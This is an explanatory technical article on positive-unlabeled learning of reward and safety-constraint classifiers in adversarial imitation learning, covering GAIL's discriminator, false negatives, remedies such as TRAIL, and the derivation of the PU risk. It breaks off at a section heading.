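# Positive-unlabeled learning of reward and safety models from demonstrations

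## The learning problem and the data it starts from

Imitation learning is machine learning in which a system acquires a skill from recordings of a human or machine expert. Many imitation methods also train a classifier, which takes a situation that the expert or the learner has been in and outputs a number between 0 and 1. A simple function of that number becomes the learner's reward. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning is a family of statistical techniques for training such a classifier when the only labeled examples are good ones and the rest are an unsorted mixture of good and bad. Researchers have applied it to reward models since 2019. It can also produce safety constraints, which are rules about which situations a machine should avoid.

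The running example is a simulated robot arm from Xu and Denil's *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Conference on Robot Learning, 2020). A Kinova Jaco arm faces a tray with three colored blocks and a toy banana, and it has to grasp the banana and lift it. At each time step, the controller receives a *state*, here a camera image, and returns an *action*, here velocities for six arm joints and three hand joints. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions, in this case a neural network. The sequence of states and actions from one attempt is a *trajectory*. Trajectories from the policy being trained are called *rollouts*. They usually go into a *replay buffer*, a large store of past experience from which the training program draws random batches.

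Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error against a *reward*, a number attached to each state. An engineer can write a reward for lifting by hand. In Xu and Denil's simulator, the true reward is between 0 and 1 and depends on the hand's distance from the banana and the banana's height above the tray. Both quantities are available exactly in the simulator but not from a real robot's camera, and writing a reward for a real robot takes a lot of engineering. *Demonstrations*, the recorded behavior of an expert, can replace the hand-written reward. Xu and Denil collected 50 for the lifting task, using as the expert another neural network that had already learned from the true reward. This is convenient in research because the true reward can also be used to grade the imitator. Outside a simulator, the expert would more likely be a person steering the arm.

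The simplest way to use the 50 recordings is behavioral cloning, which trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Small mistakes then carry the arm into states that no recording covers, where it makes bigger ones, so cloning tends to need many demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning instead searches for a reward under which the expert's behavior would be optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. Because it uses whole trajectories, mistakes do not compound in the same way, but many versions have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward.

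### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, got rid of that inner loop. Their method, GAIL, is the best-known work in its area according to *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024), and several later methods follow the same plan. It uses two networks. One is the policy. The other is the *discriminator*, D(s), which takes a state and outputs a number between 0 and 1, high if the state looks like the expert's and low if it looks like the agent's. Training the discriminator means maximizing

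L(D) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_agent[log(1 − D(s))],

where E_expert is an average over states from the demonstrations and E_agent an average over states from the rollouts (logarithms are natural throughout). The sum is largest when D is near 1 on every demonstration state and near 0 on every rollout state. The procedure then runs in a loop:

1. Run the current policy and collect rollouts.
2. Take a batch of demonstration states and a batch of rollout states, and change the discriminator's weights slightly so that L(D) goes up.
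3. Give each rollout state the reward −log(1 − D(s)).
4. Change the policy slightly so that it earns more of this reward, and go back to step 1.

The reward rises steeply as D(s) nears 1, the expert end of the scale. It is 0.11 at D(s) = 0.1, 0.69 at 0.5, 2.30 at 0.9 and 4.61 at 0.99. An arm that grasps the banana as the expert does therefore receives more reward than one that waves above the tray, even though no one has defined a grasp.

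The density ratio r(s) is the density of state s in the demonstrations divided by its density in the rollouts. For a fixed policy, the discriminator that maximizes L(D) is D(s) = r(s) / (1 + r(s)), and the reward becomes log(1 + r(s)). States that the expert visits nine times as often as the agent get D = 0.9. As the agent visits them more, the ratio and the reward fall. If the two distributions coincide, r is 1 and D is 0.5 everywhere, and every state has the same reward, log 2 ≈ 0.69. Ho and Ermon showed that, with the best possible discriminator, L(D) equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, up to a constant, so a policy that lowers L(D) moves its behavior toward the expert's.

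"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tests its method, GAIL, on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, regardless of the number of demonstrations. On a three-dimensional humanoid it matched the expert, while behavioral cloning never got past 60%. Behavioral cloning did better on one task, Reacher. GAIL also needed about as many interactions with the simulator as training the expert from the true reward had taken.

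The lifting experiment differs from Ho and Ermon's original method in two ways that matter later. First, Ho and Ermon's discriminator takes a state and an action, while Xu and Denil's takes only the state. Xu and Denil therefore don't need the expert's actions, and they say that using states alone makes the method more robust. Second, Ho and Ermon compare the expert's data with new rollouts from the current policy, while Xu and Denil sample from a replay buffer that also holds attempts by earlier, less skilled policies. Strictly speaking, this requires a statistical correction (importance sampling), but they left it out and report that they did not need it.

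In every formula here, 1 stands for the expert or success side. Some papers do the reverse. Ho and Ermon put the agent at 1 and treat log D as a cost that the policy should reduce. Replacing D by 1 − D and negating the cost gives the reward −log(1 − D(s)), so the two versions are the same method, but mixing them causes errors. The first version of Xu and Denil (2019) printed the discriminator objective with the agent at 1 next to the reward −log(1 − D(s)), which only makes sense with the expert at 1. Code that followed both lines literally would reward the agent for looking like itself. The 2020 version corrects the objective and has a footnote about the switch. With unfamiliar code, it is worth feeding a few demonstrations to the trained discriminator to check whether they score near 1 or near 0.

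### Loss, risk and the class prior

Papers on PU learning describe the same discriminator in the vocabulary of classification. Each state belongs to one of two classes. For the lifting task, *positive* means success and *negative* means failure. Demonstrations are labeled positive, on the assumption that the expert succeeds. *Unlabeled* states are also either positive or negative, but nobody has recorded which.

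A *loss function* assigns a penalty to each output, given the true class. GAIL uses the *logistic loss*, which is −log D(s) for a positive and −log(1 − D(s)) for a negative. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the state is positive and 2.30 if it is negative, and the loss grows without limit as a wrong output becomes more confident. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, whose estimator Xu and Denil adopted, write the same loss as ln(1 + exp(−z)). Here z is the network's raw score, before a sigmoid function maps it to between 0 and 1, with its sign reversed for negatives. GAIL's reward for a rollout state is also −log(1 − D(s)), the discriminator's loss when that state is a negative.

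The *risk* of a classifier is its expected loss over the whole population of states. It splits into two parts,

R(D) = η · R_P⁺(D) + (1 − η) · R_N⁻(D).

R_P⁺ is the average loss on positives for the label "positive", R_N⁻ is the average loss on negatives for the label "negative", and η is the *class prior*, the fraction of the population that is truly positive. In imitation learning the population is the unlabeled data, so η is the fraction of the replay buffer that counts as success. If η is 0.2, a discriminator with an average loss of 0.3 on successes and 0.1 on failures has a risk of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14.

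Positive-negative (PN) learning estimates both parts of the risk from labeled examples of both classes. GAIL is PN learning with rollouts in place of the labeled negatives. With this substitution, −L(D) equals twice the risk above at η = 0.5.

For a discriminator that classifies single states, η must be the fraction of states that are positive, which can differ from the fraction of attempts that succeed if failures run longer than successes. The first second of a successful lift also looks much like the first second of a failed one. Xu and Denil describe trajectories as successes or failures but train on states, and they leave open whether an early frame from a successful attempt is a positive. They also hold η fixed during training, although it should rise as the policy improves and successes accumulate in the buffer.

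### How the data were collected

PU data can arise in two ways, and the correct formula for the risk depends on which.

In the *two-sample* setting, the positives and the unlabeled data come from separate samples. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk (2023), in *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data*, give the example of two medical databases, one of patients with a disease and one of the general population, which includes undiagnosed cases. The unlabeled set is then representative of the whole population, with the same share η of positives. Robot imitation normally fits this setting. The 50 demonstrations come from the expert and the buffer comes from the agent, and Xu and Denil state the two-sample setting explicitly.

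In the *single-sample* setting, there is one dataset and some of its positives are labeled. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk give the example of a poll that asks drivers whether they text while driving. Drivers who say yes are labeled positives, and the unlabeled rest are a mixture of those who don't text and those who won't admit it. A robotics team would have similar data if it logged 1,000 grasps, 400 of them successful, and a technician marked only 300 of the successes. The 700 unlabeled grasps would then include 100 successes, or about 14%, compared with 40% in the whole log.

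In general, if α is the share of positives in the whole dataset and f is the *label frequency*, the probability that a positive carries a label, the share of positives left among the unlabeled is

α(1 − f) / (1 − αf),

provided the labels fall on positives at random (the SCAR assumption, for "selected completely at random"). With α at one half, this share is 47% when one positive in ten has a label and 9% when nine in ten do.

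The distinction matters for the loss function because PU methods estimate the loss on the missing negatives from an average over the whole population. In two-sample data, the unlabeled set represents the population, so the average can be taken over that set alone. In single-sample data, the average has to include both labeled and unlabeled examples. No other term changes, but Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk show that leaving this one unchanged gives the wrong risk in all but very special cases. In their experiments, the error did significant damage mainly when half or more of the positives had labels. The technician's log, with f = 0.75, is well within that range. They also complain, with some reason, that researchers often apply two-sample methods to single-sample data, sometimes just after stating the assumption that rules this out.

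The label frequency is also defined in the two-sample setting, once the samples are pooled. For example, with 50 demonstration states, 950 buffer states and η = 0.2, the buffer holds 190 positives and the pool holds 240, so f is 50/240, or about 0.21. In their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) give conversions between the label frequency and the class prior for both settings, and they warn readers to check the setting before using anyone's software. Terms and symbols also vary between papers. Bekker and Davis call the two-sample setting "case-control" and the single-sample setting "single-training-set". They write c for the label frequency and α for the class prior, which for single-sample data means the share of positives in the whole dataset. Kiryo and colleagues write the class prior as π with a subscript and use η for their optimizer's step size.

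A replay buffer only roughly fits the two-sample setting. The theory assumes independent draws from one fixed population, but neighboring frames of a rollout are nearly identical, and the population shifts with each policy update. Some teams also seed the buffer with demonstrations to speed up learning, which raises the share of positives, so η has to increase to match.

### Two classifiers from the same kind of data

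PU learning can train two kinds of model from demonstrations and rollouts. The first separates success from failure, and its output serves as a reward, as in the lifting task. The second separates *feasible* states, which some unwritten safety rule allows, from *infeasible* states, which it forbids. The second model is usually a constraint network, ζ(s), that scores how likely a state is to be feasible. A policy can then be trained to maximize an ordinary reward while staying in states where ζ(s) is high.

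Suppose the arm must never swing over the side of the tray where a person stands. The expert knew this rule and followed it, so every demonstrated state is feasible. The agent hasn't been told the rule, so its rollouts mix allowed and forbidden states. The demonstrations are again the positives and the rollouts the unlabeled set, but η is now the feasible fraction of the rollouts. A reward model and a constraint network can disagree about the same state, because an arm can fumble the banana in the middle of the tray without breaking any rule, or lift it successfully by way of the forbidden side. If a reward model overrates a failure, the agent learns the wrong behavior. If a constraint network labels an infeasible state as feasible, someone may get hurt, whereas a network that forbids too much mostly makes the arm slower or less capable.

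### Where PU learning came from

The mathematical theory of learning from positive and unlabeled data goes back at least to François Denis's *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries* (1998). In *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2005), Denis, Gilleron and Letouzey designed algorithms that need only these two kinds of data. Progress on relaxing the assumptions has been slower than progress on the algorithms. A 2025 NeurIPS paper with the same main title notes that most existing work still assumes that the labeled positives are representative, that the class prior is known, or both.

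Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, made the subject practical for many people. Their method trains an ordinary classifier to tell labeled examples from unlabeled ones in single-sample data. If the labeled examples are a random sample of the positives, the classifier's ideal output is the true probability of being positive multiplied by f. Dividing by f recovers that probability, though ranking examples doesn't require the division. In a synthetic test with 20% of the positives labeled, they estimated f as 0.193 from 20 labeled validation examples. They also applied the method to real data, using 2,453 records from a specialized protein database as positives and 4,906 records from a general protein database as unlabeled examples. Manual inspection showed that 348 of the unlabeled records were positives. Because the two sets came from separate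 sources, this was two-sample data, as they acknowledged, although their theory was for the single-sample setting.

In 2014, Marthinus du Plessis, Gang Niu and Masashi Sugiyama instead derived an unbiased estimate of the classification risk from positive and unlabeled data. The estimate was hard to optimize because it could have false minima. In 2015 they published a more general form that avoids these minima for certain losses, including the logistic loss, as long as the model is simple enough. Kiryo and colleagues adapted the estimate to deep networks in 2017 and pointed out that this advantage does not hold for neural networks.

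Xu and Denil applied this estimate to reward learning in 2019. Like GAIL, their method alternates between training the discriminator and the policy, and uses the demonstrations as positives. But it treats the replay buffer as unlabeled data rather than as negatives, as GAIL does.

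## Deciding whether rollouts should count as failures

Counting every rollout state as a negative, as GAIL does, causes little harm while the arm almost never lifts the banana, because nearly all the labels are right. As the arm improves, more of these labels are wrong.

### Why the score of a success falls

Let p_E(s) be the density of state s in the demonstrations and p_U(s) its density in the rollouts. The state contributes

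p_E(s) log D(s) + p_U(s) log(1 − D(s))

to the GAIL objective L(D). A flexible enough network can choose D(s) separately for each state, so it maximizes L(D) by maximizing each contribution on its own. The slope of the contribution with respect to D(s) is p_E(s)/D(s) − p_U(s)/(1 − D(s)), which is zero when

D(s) = p_E(s) / (p_E(s) + p_U(s)).

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) derives the optimum in the same way. Dividing the numerator and denominator by p_U(s) gives the earlier form, r(s) / (1 + r(s)). The optimum depends only on how often the expert and the agent visit a state, not on whether the state is good.

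Suppose every state is either of type A (success) or type B (failure), and every expert state is of type A. Then p_E(A) is 1, and p_U(A) is the fraction of time the agent spends in A.

| Agent's time in A | D(A) | Reward for A, −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 2.40 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.75 |

A is equally good in all three rows. Its score falls because finding the arm in A becomes weaker evidence of whether the expert or the agent was in control. The expert never visits B, so D(B) and the reward for B stay at 0. Success therefore still gets a higher reward than failure, and the best policy doesn't change. But the gap between the two rewards has shrunk by more than two thirds, so errors in the discriminator matter more. Any fixed cutoff also stops working. A monitor that accepts states with scores above 0.6 would accept A in the second row and reject it in the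 third.

### Shortcuts

This fall would happen even with unlimited data and a perfect discriminator, though in the example D(A) can't go below 0.5. With a real discriminator it can fall much further, because a camera image shows the lighting, the background and other objects as well as the grasp, and the network can use any of these to tell the expert from the agent.

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) describes how the discriminator comes to rely on irrelevant features. Early in training, the agent is clumsy, so its behavior is easy to tell from the demonstrator's. As the agent improves, behavior distinguishes the two less well, and the discriminator has to rely more on features unrelated to the task. In the extreme case, D is near 1 on every demonstration and near 0 on every rollout, so a successful rollout receives no more reward than a failed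 one.

This happened in a simulated task in which a robot arm had to lift a red block. With two extra blocks on the table, GAIL discriminators reached perfect accuracy by memorizing the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. A GAIL variant performed much better when the agent's attempts started from positions copied from the demonstrations, which made memorizing useless. The same variant performed worse when the gripper was a different color in the demonstrations than in the agent's attempts.

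More demonstrations make it harder for the discriminator to memorize block positions, so that shortcut is overfitting in the strict sense. They don't stop it from using the gripper color, which identifies the source of every image. Because the expert's images and the agent's then have no overlap, the formula above gives a D of exactly 1 or 0. Papers on imitation learning tend to call both problems discriminator overfitting.

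Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much the wrong labels lower an agent's success rate. Their agents followed written instructions, such as "go to the yellow key", in a grid world called BabyAI. The researchers used the true reward, which the agent never saw, to find successful rollouts and remove them from the discriminator's negatives. On one task with about 2,000 demonstrations, this raised the success rate from 52.3% to 99.5%. With all 125,000 demonstrations, the rate rose only from 98.7% to 99.7%.

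In the second comparison, an agent that succeeds 98.7% of the time produces many wrongly labeled successes, yet they did little damage. This suggests that the falling optimum isn't very harmful by itself, and that wrong labels hurt mostly by pushing the discriminator to memorize a small set of demonstrations. Wrong labels are only part of the problem, since removing them on the hardest task, with the smallest set of demonstrations, raised the success rate from 26.9% to only 66.7%.

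### From "expert or agent?" to "success or failure?"

Outside a simulator, the true reward is not available for filtering. Xu and Denil start from the same diagnosis and conclude that the discriminator should instead separate success from failure, regardless of who produced them. This would be easy if the rollouts were labeled, because successful rollouts would join the demonstrations as positives and failed ones would be the negatives. In the example above, an ideal classifier would give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0 in every row. Because the rollouts are unlabeled, Xu and Denil use a PU loss to estimate what the labels would have shown.

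The new question makes it more important to decide which states are successes. Xu and Denil leave open how to label early frames, but the BabyAI experiments give some evidence. When Żołna and colleagues gave the GAIL discriminator partial trajectories as well as complete ones, and counted the expert's partial trajectories as positives, success on the hardest task fell from 94.9% to 85.0%. They think this happened because the start of an expert's attempt looks much like a failed attempt by the agent, and they recommend counting the expert's partial trajectories as negatives.

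Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020) make the same argument about image generators in *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN*. A generative adversarial network (GAN), the design that GAIL borrows, trains a generator against a discriminator that separates real images from generated ones. Guo and colleagues object to calling a generated image fake when it looks as good as a real one, so they treat generated images as unlabeled. On CIFAR-10 images, this lowered a standard GAN's score from 43.4 to 31.0 (lower is better), but one variant got slightly worse on images of handwritten digits.

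They claim that training still ends only when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and every image gets a score equal to the class prior. At that point, their formula still classes a fixed share of the generated images as low-quality. In imitation learning, then, treating rollouts as unlabeled doesn't fully prevent good ones from being counted as failures if the class prior stays fixed while the agent improves.

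### The case for the standard loss

GAIL was designed to produce a constant score at the end of training. Ho and Ermon describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which is roughly how often it visits each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. No two policies have the same occupancy measure, so an agent that matches the expert's occupancy measure has the expert's policy. The score is then one half everywhere. On this view, the falling score of A is useful feedback because it shows that the agent is catching up with the expert. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still presents GAIL this way.

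Ho and Ermon accept that exact matching is impractical in large environments. A finite set of demonstrations misses most combinations of state and action, and exact matching would prevent the agent from ever visiting the missing ones "simply due to lack of data". GAIL therefore uses a smoother penalty for differences between the two distributions.

Whether matching the expert is the right goal depends on the task. Suppose the arm can grasp the banana from the left or the right, and either is fine. The expert grasps from the left in 80% of the demonstrations, while the agent always succeeds but grasps from the left only 20% of the time. Among states that show a grasp, the standard optimum is 0.8 for the left and 0.2 for the right, which gives rewards of 1.61 and 0.22. The agent can then increase its reward only by grasping from the left more often, even though it already succeeds every time.

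Counting every rollout as a failure rewards a policy for resembling the demonstrations in every detail, which is right when the task is to copy a dance. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa et al., 2018) trained simulated humanoids to reproduce recorded backflips, kicks and dances, and measured the error in their joint angles, so a humanoid that danced well but differently would have failed. The same reward would be a mistake for an instruction like "build an L-like shape from red blocks", an example from *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill et al., 2018), because the shape can go anywhere and face any way.

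Matching the demonstrations also preserves habits that nobody wrote down, such as keeping the arm away from the person beside the tray. A success classifier gives the agent no reason to copy these habits.

A score near one half can mean that the agent has matched the expert or that the discriminator is weak. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a game with a peg and a ball, reports a GAIL run in which training was stable and the discriminator was right 55–60% of the time, but the agent played badly. The discriminator had learned that experts keep the peg close to the ball, but it judged single frames, so it could not use anything that unfolds over time. The researchers also froze its weights at times, depending on its accuracy, which may have helped keep that accuracy low.

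### What other remedies assume

Several remedies still train the discriminator to distinguish expert data from agent data, but try to prevent it from relying on shortcuts. They don't correct the falling optimum, and each works only under certain conditions.

*Data augmentation* distorts the images before they reach the discriminator. Żołna, Reed and colleagues varied brightness, contrast and color, cropped and rotated the images, added noise, and sometimes left out one camera's images. This works if engineers can anticipate the irrelevant differences and obscure them without hiding the task. In the block-lifting task, where the maximum reward was 200, augmentation raised the GAIL variant's reward from about 115 to 165. With two extra blocks on the table, it raised the reward from about 5 to only 30. The distortions leave the arrangement of the blocks visible, so the discriminator could still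 memorize it.

*Limited capacity* means making the discriminator too small to memorize much. In 2018, Scott Reed and colleagues put a tiny discriminator on top of fixed image features. In the later block-lifting tests, a version with features from a random, untrained network performed fairly well despite the extra blocks. The method depends on the task being easier to recognize than the shortcut. Often the task is harder to recognize. For example, the color of a gripper is a much simpler feature than a good grasp. Żołna, Reed and colleagues point out that stronger regularization makes things worse in such cases.

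Peng and colleagues use an *information bottleneck*. An encoder turns each state into a noisy code, and the discriminator sees only the code. Training keeps the information that the code carries about the state below one bit, the amount needed to separate expert from agent perfectly. The amount of noise adjusts automatically to maintain this limit. On the backflip, the average joint error fell from 0.74 radians with GAIL to 0.36, compared with 0.26 for a hand-written reward. When the demonstration was a video of running, GAIL failed to learn the gait, but the bottleneck version succeeded. The limit is intended to make the discriminator rely on the most telling differences between expert and agent. Those may not be the relevant ones, and a difference in gripper color could easily take up all the information the code is allowed to carry.

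*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (TRAIL) uses knowledge about the task instead. The designer supplies two sets of images, one from the expert and one from the agent, that differ only in irrelevant ways. By default these are the first ten frames of each episode, before much of the task has been done. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these images correctly, training pushes it to unlearn the features it used. In the task with extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180, compared with 30 for the best comparable GAIL variant. The method requires early frames to contain the same irrelevant differences as later ones and almost no task behavior. Consistent with this, results got gradually worse when the researchers used more than 20 frames. TRAIL would also miss a shadow or camera shift that appears only halfway through an attempt.

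TRAIL also ends the agent's episodes early once the discriminator's score has stayed above its running median for ten steps, so that few successes are included among the negatives. This reduces mislabeling directly, but only if a high score already indicates success. Stopping episodes based on the true reward worked clearly better.

Bahdanau and colleagues also act on the labels. Their method ranks the states in the replay buffer by score, discards the highest, and trains on the rest as negatives. In a grid world, keeping only the lowest 25% gave the best results, a 99.5% success rate. When they kept more, training started faster but performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps. The share to keep is a guess at the fraction of failures, 1 − η in the notation here, and they recommend tuning it for each task. The method also needs the discriminator to rank states correctly already.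 If the agent finds a failure that scores highly, the filter discards the example that could have corrected the score. PU learning also needs a value for η, but it doesn't have to decide which individual rollouts are successes.

For agents that follow instructions, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues avoid the problem by pairing each rollout with a randomly chosen wrong instruction. A rollout that succeeds at "go to the yellow key" almost certainly fails at "go to the red ball", so it can safely serve as a negative example for the second instruction. Combined with a second discriminator that detects unfinished attempts, this method reached at least 96.5% on all three main tasks with the smallest sets of demonstrations. The method needs a task with many goals, though a single task can be embedded in a larger family of tasks.

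We can't use these numbers to rank the remedies, because they come from experiments on humanoids, robot arms and grid worlds that measure success differently. The remedies can also be combined. Xu and Denil apply the TRAIL paper's data augmentation to their own discriminators, but their method's performance still eventually declines on the manipulation tasks.

Recent work still treats the problem as open. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) trains its discriminator with essentially the 2016 loss. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) attributes unstable learning in GAIL to how it computes the reward from the discriminator. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) notes that adversarial losses depend heavily on the coverage and quality of the demonstrations,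 and that attempts to use fewer demonstrations make this worse, which fits the BabyAI results. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) attributes the instability to using a classifier at all, and to training it at the same time as the policy. It found an unstable discriminator when testing a later GAIL-style method for learning movements, and proposes learning an energy function as the reward instead.

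## Writing the discriminator loss with rollouts as unlabeled data

Training a discriminator to separate success from failure requires its average loss on failures, but nobody has labeled any failures. PU learning gets this average by subtraction, using only the demonstrations and the unlabeled rollouts.

### Finding the loss on failures by subtraction

Let p_P(s) be the density of successful states and p_N(s) the density of failed ones. A fraction η of the rollout states are successes, so the density of the rollouts is

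p_U(s) = η · p_P(s) + (1 − η) · p_N(s).

Now label every rollout state "negative", as GAIL does, and call the average loss R_U⁻. Since the rollouts are a mixture, this average is a mixture too:

R_U⁻ = η · R_P⁻ + (1 − η) · R_N⁻.

Here R_N⁻ is still the average loss on failures for the label "negative", which is correct for them. R_P⁻ is the average loss on successes for the same label, which is wrong for them. *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning* (2016) writes the risk of treating unlabeled data as negative in exactly this form. Moving one term to the other side gives the identity behind most PU methods:

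(1 − η) · R_N⁻ = R_U⁻ − η · R_P⁻.

Measuring the left side directly would take labeled failures. The right side needs only R_U⁻, which comes from the replay buffer, and R_P⁻, which comes from the demonstrations. This works if the demonstrations are a fair sample of all successes, so that p_E can stand in for p_P. Substituting the identity into the ordinary risk, η · R_P⁺ + (1 − η) · R_N⁻, gives the PU risk:

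R = η · R_P⁺ − η · R_P⁻ + R_U⁻.

Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 states, 200 of them successes, and the discriminator outputs 0.9 on every success and 0.1 on every failure. If all 1,000 are labeled negative, each success has a loss of 2.303 and each failure 0.105, so the average loss R_U⁻ is 0.545. The demonstrations also score 0.9, so their average loss under the negative label, R_P⁻, is 2.303. Subtracting 0.2 × 2.303 from 0.545 leaves 0.084, which is 0.8 × 0.105, the failures' true share of the risk. This calculation requires knowing that about 200 of the states are successes, but not which ones.

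*Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) applies the identity in reinforcement learning to avoid the systematic bias of treating all unlabeled examples as negatives.

### The new objective, term by term

With the logistic loss, the PU risk is

R(D) = −η · E_expert[log D(s)] + η · E_expert[log(1 − D(s))] − E_agent[log(1 − D(s))].

*Alternate Estimation of a Classifier and the Class-Prior* (2018) prints the same formula in its own symbols. To compare it with GAIL, reverse all the signs and divide by η. The discriminator then maximizes

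L_PU(D) = E_expert[log D(s)] − E_expert[log(1 − D(s))] + (1/η) · E_agent[log(1 − D(s))].

The first term is the same as in GAIL and increases when the demonstrations get high scores. The last term increases when the rollouts get low scores, so it lowers the scores of all rollouts, including the successful ones. GAIL has this term too, but with a weight of 1 instead of 1/η. The middle term, which GAIL doesn't have, raises the scores of the demonstrations a second time. Successful rollouts look like demonstrations, so the middle term also raises their scores and offsets the reduction they wrongly get from the last term. It doesn't do this for failed rollouts, which don't look like demonstrations.

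The first two terms can be combined. If z is the network's raw score before the sigmoid, then log D − log(1 − D) = z, and the objective becomes

L_PU(D) = E_expert[z(s)] + (1/η) · E_agent[log(1 − D(s))].

The GAIL loss pushes a demonstration state's raw score up with strength 1 − D, which is almost zero by D = 0.99. With the PU loss, that strength is always 1, so only the rollouts can stop the demonstrations' scores from rising. The PU loss pushes rollout states' scores down with strength D/η, compared with D in GAIL.

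Dividing by η doesn't change which discriminator is best, but changes the size of each training step. Xu and Denil minimize R directly instead of maximizing L_PU. At η = 0.2 the two gradients differ by a factor of five, so a learning rate that suits one may not suit the other.

### The best score for each state

As with GAIL, a flexible enough network can choose the score of each state separately. State s contributes

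p_E(s) log D(s) − p_E(s) log(1 − D(s)) + (1/η) · p_U(s) log(1 − D(s))

to L_PU(D). The slope of this contribution with respect to D(s) is

p_E(s) / [D(s)(1 − D(s))] − p_U(s) / [η(1 − D(s))].

Setting the slope to zero and multiplying through by 1 − D(s) gives p_E(s)/D(s) = p_U(s)/η, and therefore

D(s) = η · p_E(s)/p_U(s) = η · r(s).

The slope is positive below this value and negative above it, so this is a maximum, as long as η · r(s) is at most 1.

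If the demonstrations are representative of all successes, η · p_E(s)/p_U(s) is also, by Bayes' rule, the probability that a rollout in state s is a success. The score is then a calibrated probability, so about 70% of the rollout states that score 0.7 are successes. *Meta-learning for Positive-unlabeled Classification* (2024) uses the same fact. It estimates the density ratio r(s) directly and combines it with a known class prior η. The classifier that makes the fewest mistakes then classifies a state as positive when η · r(s) is above one half.

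In theory, η · r(s) never exceeds 1, because p_U contains η · p_P. If 20% of the rollout states are successes, no kind of success can be more than five times as common in the demonstrations as in the rollouts. A larger ratio is evidence that the estimate of η is too high, that the demonstrations overrepresent that kind of success, or that the sample is too small.

### How the scores differ from GAIL's

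GAIL's optimum is r/(1 + r), and the PU optimum is η · r. Both increase with the same density ratio r, so with unlimited data they rank states identically, except that the PU score can't distinguish between states once it reaches 1. A perfect GAIL discriminator D can be converted into the PU score using η · D/(1 − D). For example, a state that GAIL scores at 0.6 has odds of 1.5, so with η = 0.5 its PU score is 0.75. With enough data, the PU loss therefore provides no information about the states that GAIL's loss doesn't.

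The scores have different meanings. In the earlier example of type A (success) and type B (failure), for instance, r(A) is 1 divided by the agent's share of time in A.

| Agent's time in A | r(A) | GAIL score | PU score, correct η | PU score, η fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.91 | 1 | none (η · r = 5) |
| 50% | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.56 |

With the correct η, A's score stays at 1 as the agent improves, so a monitor can use the same cutoff throughout. With η fixed at 0.5, A's score is 1 when the agent succeeds half the time but falls to 0.56 when it succeeds 90% of the time. If the agent always succeeded, r(A) would be 1 and the score would be 0.5, the same as GAIL's. Most of the calibration advantage therefore depends on updating η. B's score is 0 in every case.

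The policy can also change, even though the ranking is the same, because the agent maximizes a sum of rewards over many steps. Take η = 0.5 and the usual reward, −log(1 − D). Suppose the agent can spend two steps in a state with r = 1, or one step in a state with r = 1.98 and one in a state the expert never visits. GAIL's rewards total 1.39 for the first option and 1.09 for the second. The PU rewards total 1.39 and 4.61, so the agent would now prefer the second. The PU reward rises much faster when r is near the top of its range, which favors behavior that reaches a few states with very high r over behavior that stays in states with moderate r.

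With a fixed η, the average reward can also fall as the policy improves, so a falling learned reward is not a sign that the policy is getting worse. In the example, if D is capped at 0.99 and η stays at 0.5, the average PU reward falls from 2.30 when the agent spends half its time in A to 0.73 when it spends 90% of its time there, while GAIL's average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.67.

### When η is too high early in training

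The first row of the table has no PU score for η = 0.5 because η · r(A) is 5, and no probability can be 5. The agent spends only 10% of its time in A, but the formula subtracts the loss that successes would have if they made up half the buffer. The density of failures in A comes out as 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. With B scored at 0, the PU risk is

R = −0.5 · log D(A) + 0.4 · log(1 − D(A)).

The estimated risk is −0.87 at D(A) = 0.9, −1.84 at 0.99 and −5.53 at 0.999999. The true risk can't be negative because it is an average of nonnegative losses, but this estimate has no lower bound, so training can always reduce it further by raising D(A).

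*Positive-Unlabeled Learning using Random Forests via Recursive Greedy Risk Minimization* (2022) runs into the same problem with decision trees, which sort examples into groups and give each group one output. The paper estimates the weight of negatives in a group by subtracting the weight of positives from the weight of unlabeled examples. If the result is below zero, the best output for the group under the non-negative risk is 1. A tree can return 1 directly, whereas a neural network trained in small steps keeps increasing its raw score.

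In the example, a score of 1 for A does no harm because A is a success. But a real network doesn't score A and B independently, so pushing the demonstrations' scores up without limit also raises the scores of similar states, such as a hand closing just beside the banana. Early in training, nearly all rollouts are failures, so almost any fixed η that suits the later stages is too high, and some of these near misses may get large rewards.

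### What changes with a finite sample

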